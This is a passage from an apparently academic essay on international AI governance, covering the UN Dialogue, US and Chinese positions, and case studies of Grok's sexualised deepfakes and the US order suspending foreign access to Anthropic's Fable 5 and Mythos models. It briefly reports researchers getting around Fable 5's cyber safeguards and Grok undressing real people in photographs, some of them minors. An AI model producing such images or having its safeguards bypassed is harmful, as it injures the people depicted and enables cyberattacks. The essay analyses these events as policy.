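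This is a good way to address a shortage of comparable knowledge, but the Panel and the Dialogue cannot deliver it in their current form. The Panel's task is to summarise research, not to write or run tests. The General Assembly created the Dialogue as a platform for discussion, although Camelli and de Mooij describe its mandate as converting a fragmented landscape into "a coherent governance architecture". They also call it a non-negotiating format, so some other body would have to negotiate the annexes. Developers would also have to hand over their models or results, and a UN framework could not compel them to do so without national law.

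Camelli and de Mooij point to climate change, migration and health, where they say progress came only after a single agreement brought scattered efforts together. Migration is not an encouraging example, because the UN's 2018 migration compact is not binding and the United States voted against it.

They rely on an old figure for the shortage of participation. They wrote in January 2026 that 118 countries "remain excluded" from international initiatives on AI governance. This is the Advisory Body's count from 2024, which covered only seven initiatives outside the UN, and by 2026 every member state could take part in the Dialogue. Attendance at Geneva is a newer, though different, measure. Only 75 states belonged to any of the seven initiatives, so at least 88 of the 163 countries present came from outside that group. The Dialogue has therefore gone a long way towards providing participation,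 in the limited sense of a seat and a chance to speak.

### What governments cannot see

An essay from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation calls the gap structural, because governments cannot see into the technology. On this view, the main shortage is knowledge, but the Panel works from existing research and does not supply the kind that is missing. Developers hold much of the information a regulator would want about a frontier model, such as internal test results and records of failures, as well as the model itself. For access, a government needs the company's consent or a law that compels disclosure.

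The word "structural" fits some governments better than others. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, at least some of which provide for evaluating models before release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to the most advanced models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not specify what officials should do with that time beyond identifying which models it covers. Still, as the companies' home state, the US can learn a good deal about their models if it chooses to. A host state such as Kenya has no comparable arrangement, and the Panel's report will not give it that access.

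Access to AI models would not solve the whole problem, even for Washington. The Panel found that AI is outpacing scientific understanding as well as governments, so officials who have access to a model may still be unable to tell what it will do.

### Misaligned interests and the need for a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published in March 2026 by Chatham House, a policy institute in London, they argue that international AI governance has failed because the main players want different things, and that better-designed summits or clearer principles cannot change this. In their account, the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry through an international agreement when it can regulate at home. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its training methods or to its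 models' weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Middle powers fear for their growth, and many developing countries prioritise access to AI over rules for it.

If governments are unwilling to close the gap, neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can do much directly to change that. Shared evidence can change minds when governments have misjudged a danger, but not when they understand it and have decided that falling behind would be worse.

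Wilkinson and colleagues expect that rapid progress may be possible only after a crisis, such as a financial collapse caused by AI or the loss of control over an AI system. They cite the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which led to new international norms on nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to the Financial Stability Board and tougher international rules for banks. They do not want a crisis, and they admit that crises have not reliably produced good governance; one of their case studies is the disjointed response to COVID-19.

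Their examples show that crises can break a deadlock, but not that a crisis is necessary, because starting from disasters leaves out the agreements that governments reached without one. For instance, the Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed the UN Guiding Principles after years of consultation, although this may have been partly because the principles were not binding.

The American incentive is also less clear-cut than Wilkinson and colleagues suggest. Washington can regulate American companies by itself, but not Chinese ones. If it came to fear Chinese models enough, it would have a reason to bargain, much as it bargained with Moscow over nuclear weapons. Wilkinson and colleagues do allow for limited cooperation in narrow areas.

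Wilkinson and colleagues found that governance after a crisis works best when it can draw on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring, so the UN bodies could still be useful. After a serious accident, governments would need a source of facts that both Washington and Beijing could accept, and a panel with members from every region is a plausible one. But the Panel has no mandate to investigate accidents. Wilkinson and colleagues would instead give formal crisis powers to national AI safety and security institutes. They would also have governments prepare in advance draft treaties, technical means of shutting models down, and private channels between rivals.

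### The American objection

The US government objects to UN governance of AI on principle as well as out of self-interest. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the United States as the only country to push back when countries discussed AI at the UN in September 2025. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, explained the objection more fully at a summit in New Delhi the following February. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that governance has to serve the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local". He criticised the UN Dialogue for maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear", and warned that centralised control in the name of safety increases the danger of tyranny.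 He also argued that rules aimed at speculative risks protect established companies and shut out developing countries.

Part of this is a serious argument about accountability. Voters can remove a national government that regulates badly but not a UN agency, and many UN members are not democracies. But the argument has little force against the Dialogue, a two-day meeting that ends with a summary and cannot impose rules on anyone. Kratsios described international efforts as either "purely symbolic" or a sacrifice of self-determination, and only the first description could apply to the Dialogue.

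Local governance also runs into the problem that Ruggie described. Kratsios said that more than three quarters of the billion people using America's leading AI platforms live outside the United States. Their governments can regulate how people use these products at home, but most have little influence over how a company in California trains and tests them. If governance must be local and the most important decisions are all made in one country, most of the people affected have no say in those decisions.

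The administration has been more open to cooperating on particular dangers. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). But he saw potential benefits in working with other countries on cyber threats, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, and said the administration had not yet decided how to proceed. The next month, the United States sent a White House adviser to speak at the Dialogue in Geneva.

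### China's support and its limits

China takes the opposite public position. At the launch of the Dialogue in September 2025, Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said that China supports the UN as "the main channel in global AI governance" (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). He asked for equal participation by all countries, a larger voice for developing ones, and standards with broad consensus. He also said that countries should resist stretching the concept of national security and prevent AI from becoming "an instrument of hegemony", which seems to be a complaint about American restrictions on technology exports.

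Ma said that developing countries participate too little, and that a lack of power underlies this. The Dialogue can help with participation. His speech did not mention outside testing of frontier models or any obligation on Chinese developers, so China's support for the Dialogue does not show that it would accept the kind of inspection that Wilkinson and colleagues think it cannot accept. Supporting a forum that emphasises sovereignty and capacity-building, and leaves out military AI, requires very little of China.

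China is also building the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026. Ma said that it and the UN Dialogue would reinforce each other. The United States leads a rival group, Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories by that summer and focuses on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. Of the three, only the UN Dialogue is designed for every country, but China and the United States, which have most of the world's AI computing power, are putting their efforts into their own groups.

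### Power outside the two leading states

Chatham House concluded in August 2026 that the Dialogue cannot bind the United States or China and its best use is to help other countries work together. In Geneva, Costa Rica suggested "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, meaning shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. Smaller groups of countries could go further by pooling computing power or agreeing on standards for detecting deepfakes.

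These technical steps could eventually give host states some of the power they lack. An American developer with most of its users abroad has a lot to lose if many countries set the same conditions for entering their markets, and compatible rules would make it easier for countries to do this. They could form a group through the Dialogue, although the Dialogue could not adopt the conditions itself.

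But these countries also want the product. Governments put capacity first in the consultations before Geneva, and a country short of computing power and skills will hesitate to threaten its supplier. Even the European Union, which has a large market and a binding AI law, has postponed that law's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

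## Two tests of the concept, Grok's images and Anthropic's restricted models

Governments outside the United States sometimes confront American AI companies. Several did so after Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing sexualised images of real people in December 2025. Six months later, the US government issued an order against Anthropic that cut off users around the world. Critics have called both episodes failures of governance, but the failures were very different.

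### Grok and the national regulators

According to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, Grok produced thousands of nonconsensual sexualised images an hour, some of them of minors. Users had discovered that they could upload a photograph of a real person and tell the chatbot to undress them. Authorities in eight jurisdictions took action against xAI, against Grok itself, or against X, the social network that carries it:

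| Jurisdiction | Action |
|---|---|
| Malaysia, Indonesia | Banned Grok |
| United Kingdom | Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act |
| France | Widened an existing inquiry and raided X's Paris offices |
| India | Demanded compliance reports |
| Brazil | Chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images or face legal action |
| European Union | The Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok |
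| California | Attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter |

57 members of the European Parliament called for a ban on "nudification" tools under the EU's AI Act, and US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores.

xAI responded by stopping Grok from making sexualised deepfakes in places where they are illegal. Just Security describes this as doing the minimum, country by country, and concludes that nobody effectively stopped the abuse. That is too sweeping, because the law did change what Grok would do for users in countries that prohibited such images. Users elsewhere could carry on.

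Even a country with a good law got only partial protection. xAI's restriction depends on where the user is, but the person in the photograph may live somewhere else. If a man in a country without such a law uploads a picture of a woman in Jakarta, Indonesia's ban does not stop him. Ruggie's typical cases were simpler in this respect because a mine mostly harms people who live near it and the host state has authority over the site.

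Just Security blames missing infrastructure rather than a lack of political will. It proposes that national AI safety institutes exchange data on cross-border incidents within 24 to 48 hours, and that major economies sign agreements requiring each to respond when another reports a serious harm. Faster data sharing would have added little in the Grok case, because major regulators reacted to the public scandal within days. A duty to respond might have helped more, but each government would still have acted within its own domestic powers, and xAI was already exploiting the differences between national laws.

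Just Security also calls Grok an easy case, because no country protects child sexual abuse material as free expression. That is true of the images of minors, but national laws on images of adults differ, and governments would need longer to agree on a common minimum for them.

### Who could use Mythos Preview

The complaint about Anthropic began when the company withheld a model from public release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an announcement dated 7 April, introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 11 named partners, among them Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

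An article in UN Today, a magazine for UN staff, called this "the governance gap" because a private company had decided who would get a powerful tool, with no mandate from any government and no international oversight. Holding the model back probably prevented harm, whereas in the usual case in Ruggie's reports a company does harm and escapes the consequences. But a company with this control over access could also release a dangerous model, so the objection does not depend on whether Anthropic chose well.

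Access was uneven between countries. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and published an assessment. Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about it. Only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, and it had not been able to test the model. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, said the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not put the model on the market, although EU guidelines treat even some internal uses as placing a model on the market. In Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026), the president of Germany's central bank asked that all relevant institutions get access, partly to avoid distorting competition.

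Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that access would widen to about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Prioritising widely used software is a sensible way to ration a defensive tool, since repairs to such software also protect people outside the programme. But it favours large suppliers over, say, a small country's water utility, and that country had no formal way to challenge the choice.

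### The June withdrawal

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, wherever they were, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to disable both versions for every customer to comply, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

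The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replied that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. In one instance the model had written code to exploit a flaw, but every other model the company tested could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but some of the officials involved reportedly came to regard the document that raised the alarm as misleading. If the finding is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this capability from attackers.

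The government used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called this letter the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and thought the legal framework plausible on its face.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by users from listed countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered every foreign national and did not say which military uses Anthropic's models enabled. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Neither provision settles whether using a model over the internet is an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled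 technology to a foreigner inside the United States legally exports it to that person's country. But a user of Fable 5 receives only the model's answers, not its weights or source code.

Commerce could reply that a rival can send a model a vast number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay counters that engineers can also reconstruct source code, with difficulty, from the machine-readable version of a program, yet the deemed-export rule exempts that version. The essay's reading of the existing rules seems the better one. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the law did not yet cover it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June.

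### Allies without a say

European politicians from the far right to the far left described the order as a "kill switch" in American hands. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that it was not aimed at Europe. Officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to pull the model for everyone, Americans included. On this account, no statute gave them a quick way to order that, so they used export law, which distinguishes between Americans and foreigners. Nationality was a poor way to identify dangerous users, since the order covered a French engineer defending a hospital network but not an American criminal.

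Christakis is probably right about the motive, but the government lifted the restrictions in a way that favoured Americans. On 26 June it allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, while foreign organisations had to wait. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter, which covered listed "trusted partners" and their foreign employees.

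Allied governments had to ask Washington for access to a private company's product. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that the British government sought an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". It also listed NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the bodies cut off, though it described ENISA as still negotiating for access to Mythos a few days earlier. The European Commission's spokesman, quoted by The Decoder, said such measures must not discriminate against partners.

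Britain's failure is the most instructive because it had both representation and technical knowledge, and neither gave it any influence over the decision. It is a party to all seven international initiatives in the Advisory Body's count, and its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupted more harmless coding work. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster reports of misuse and staff for joint research. The stricter filter applied to users worldwide, but no other government took part in the settlement Anthropic described.

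Foreign users can look for other suppliers. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the order pushed them towards Chinese models that anyone can download and run. They treat the Chinese company Z.ai's release of such a model the next day as a response to the order. Z.ai may have marketed the model in response, but it could not have trained a frontier model overnight. Their broader point about trust is more convincing, because a government that has seen users lose access in an evening has a reason to want a model that nobody can switch off, although nobody could withdraw such a model if it turned out to be dangerous.

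### Approval without a licensing law

The withdrawal changed the meaning of the US government's voluntary arrangements. The executive order of 2 June that created them stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* observed that the same section still laid the foundation for a mandatory system by providing for a government benchmark to determine when a model has become dangerous.

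After the action against Anthropic, companies had good reason to treat government requests as orders. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the administration's request. By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, under rules the administration reportedly finalised in early August but would not publish. "De facto" is a fair description, although two cases in one summer are too few to show how consistently the government will use this power.

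The secrecy also matters abroad. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's institute could lose its early access, and countries that have never had such access would find it harder to get.

Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, in the newsletter Transformer, also accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the June action arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold.

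### How much of Ruggie's mechanism applies

Ruggie attributed the governance gap to weak host states, competition for investment, reluctant home states and the legal separation of companies within a group. The first cause applies to AI in an altered form. France and Britain have capable regulators and courts, but their authority does not extend to decisions a developer makes in California. A host state can close a mine, but its strongest sanction against a foreign chatbot is to block its own people's access.

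Competition for investment explains little in either case. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, and the European governments that complained about Anthropic wanted access to its models rather than investment. However, their dependence on a supplier can have a similar effect to competition for investment.

The home state faces a different kind of competition, because many in Washington fear that regulating American developers would hand the lead to China. Graylin and Rosenwasser answer that China already requires a security assessment before any public launch, and that more than 700 generative models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. China's controls show that review before release is compatible with rapid development, though they are not a model for other countries because they cover political content as well as safety.

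The idea that home states are reluctant to act against their own companies fits the Grok case better than the Anthropic case. In Just Security's account, the American response to Grok consisted of letters from one state's attorney general and some senators. The federal government acted against Anthropic three days after the release, and was reluctant only to adopt public rules that would also bind itself. Its stated purpose was national security, whereas Ruggie wanted home states to prevent harm to people abroad. A home state can therefore act forcefully and leave those people no better protected, and in June the American government took a defensive tool away from some of them.

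The legal separation between companies hardly mattered. Regulators pursued both X and xAI, and the Commerce Department needed to write to only one company. A developer that runs a model on servers it controls can change it for every user at once, and Anthropic did so within hours. xAI could have removed Grok's undressing feature worldwide in the same way.

The main problem remaining in the second case was that people and governments abroad had no say. Americans had little more, because the government issued its letter without a hearing and had not published it, but they could at least vote and lobby Congress for a better law. Calling the foreign part of the problem a governance gap stretches Ruggie's definition, which concerns the harmful effects of economic actors, because here a government was using its authority over a company.

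### Protect, respect and remedy

The UN human rights office's B-Tech project advises technology companies on applying the UN Guiding Principles, including to how customers use their products. The Principles' three pillars fit the Grok case well. Several states tried to protect people by enforcing their own laws. xAI's country-by-country policy conflicts with the second pillar, which holds that a company must respect human rights whether or not the local state enforces them. Human rights due diligence would have meant assessing the image tool before launch. It should have been easy to foresee that some people would use it to undress strangers in photographs.

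Anthropic did much more to anticipate harm. It withheld Mythos Preview, and before releasing Fable 5 it had the American and British governments and private testers attack the safeguards for thousands of hours. Afterwards it opened a channel for researchers to report weaknesses. These steps resemble the assessment and tracking that Ruggie asked for, but they dealt with security, which is only one part of human rights. They also left the company to decide who should have access. Reddie warns that AI companies are becoming gatekeepers with commercial incentives that may not match the public interest. Anthropic evidently does not think its own precautions are enough, since it called the lack of stronger safety mechanisms across the industry alarming in a passage quoted in CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*.

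Remedy was the weakest pillar. None of the official actions against Grok that Just Security lists would compensate the people in the images. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. But Congress gave platforms until May 2026 to set up the removal process, so victims could not yet rely on it when the scandal broke. Even with a takedown process in place, others may copy an image before the platform removes it.

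Anthropic's customers received an apology, and those with standing could sue the government in an American court. CEPA, a Washington think tank, concluded that allied governments had no meaningful recourse. The Guiding Principles would not have given them any, because the third pillar provides for remedy only to victims of human rights abuses by businesses. Losing access to a commercial model is rarely a human rights abuse, even when it makes a hospital's network harder to defend.

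### Whether national law was enough

Both cases give some support to the view, close to Kratsios's, that national law is enough when governments choose to use it. xAI restricted Grok where the images were illegal, so other countries could ban them too. The United States removed two frontier models from the world market in an evening without a new statute or treaty. On this view, governments lack political will, and another international body would not supply it.

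The argument holds for harms that a government can stop at its own border, but not for the woman in Jakarta, whose government cannot control what users elsewhere do with her photograph. Another weakness is that the American government's legal authority was doubtful. If a court held that using a model is not an export, the government would lose the power it relied on in June. Only the developer's home state had that power. Britain could have banned Fable 5 for British users, but it had no law that could restore access to the model.
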